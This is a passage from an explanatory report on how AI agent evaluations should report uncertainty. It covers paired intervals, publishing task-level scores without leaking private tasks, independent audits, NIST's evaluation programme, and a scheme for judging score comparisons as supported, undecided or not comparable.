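One objection to fuller reporting is that agent evaluations are too expensive to repeat. Testing Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort in the Standard harness cost $26,098, so five such tests would cost about $130,000.

Evaluators can report a paired interval from a single run of each model on the same tasks. The interval includes both prediction noise and data noise, and calculating it takes almost no compute. Further runs make it narrower.

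Evaluators limited to 100 trials per model can run each of 100 randomly chosen tasks once. With the variances from the 500-task plan, they would report an interval of about 12 points on either side of the estimate. That interval may be too wide to support the claim they hoped to make, but it accurately reflects their evidence.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not say which practices evaluators with limited resources should prioritize. Most entries in the example report are a good place to start, because evaluators already have the information, such as the harness version and the number of excluded tasks, and would save no money by leaving it out.

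### Leaks from private tasks

Publishing task-level scores without the task text avoids most of the risk that developers will see private tasks and include them in a model's training data. Each row of the file needs only a random code for the task, another for its source, and the number of trials each model passed. Readers can use these to calculate the paired difference and correct for related tasks.

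However, outsiders can't find faulty tasks from scores alone. In such a file, the FrontierMath problems with wrong reference answers would have looked like ordinary failures. Transcripts could reveal more, but they usually contain the task text. The Princeton researchers used transcripts from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, to find that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models they tested, which final scores would not have shown.

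For private tasks, the best substitute is a private audit. An independent reviewer reads the tasks and a sample of transcripts under a confidentiality agreement, reruns some trials, and publishes the number of faults found and how far the rerun scores differed from the original ones. Readers have to trust the reviewer, but that is better than trusting a developer's account of its own model.

A public body can also hold the tasks and run the tests. NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as using exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, researchers can contribute datasets and receive comparative results for leading models, while developers can submit models but can't see the data. Withholding the data from developers makes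 leaks less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the tasks are sound.

### False confidence from error bars

Error bars can also make a bad comparison look rigorous. If a parser misreads B's answers, reporting A's lead with an interval of 2.5 to 3.5 points is more misleading than reporting only 3 points, because readers may take the narrow interval as a sign of quality.

This is a good argument against publishing an interval by itself. But omitting the interval wouldn't fix the parser, and readers would lose their protection against chance results. It is better to publish the interval with a list of the noise it includes and the checks on the setup. NIST's draft includes a similar caution that the analysis may not account for prompt format or the conditions in which the tasks run.

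### Three verdicts

A reader can judge a published lead as supported, undecided or not comparable. The verdict applies to a particular claim, so the same scores can support a claim about the listed tasks but leave a broader claim undecided.

A claim is supported if the conditions match and the interval accounts for the right sources of noise and excludes zero. The example report narrowly meets this standard. Without the words "the only comparison planned", a reader would need to know how many models the evaluators tested. If they had picked A and B from ten models after seeing the scores, the lead would have to reach 4.8 points, and the verdict would be undecided.

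A claim is undecided if the conditions match but chance could explain the lead. The launch announcement's 71% to 69% result would be undecided if the announcement had shown that both models were given the same test. Settling it would require knowing how many tasks the models disagreed on. If they disagreed on 20 instead of the 105 that the rule of thumb assumes, the lead would be significant.

Two scores are not comparable if a difference in the task version, grader or setup could explain the gap, or if the report doesn't give enough detail to rule this out. For example, the MLE-Bench scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5 are not comparable because GPT-5 had a longer time limit. Comparing the models requires GPT-4o's score under the longer limit. In the maintainers' illustrative figures, GPT-5's lead under equal limits is well within the noise, so the verdict would change only from "not comparable"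 to "undecided".
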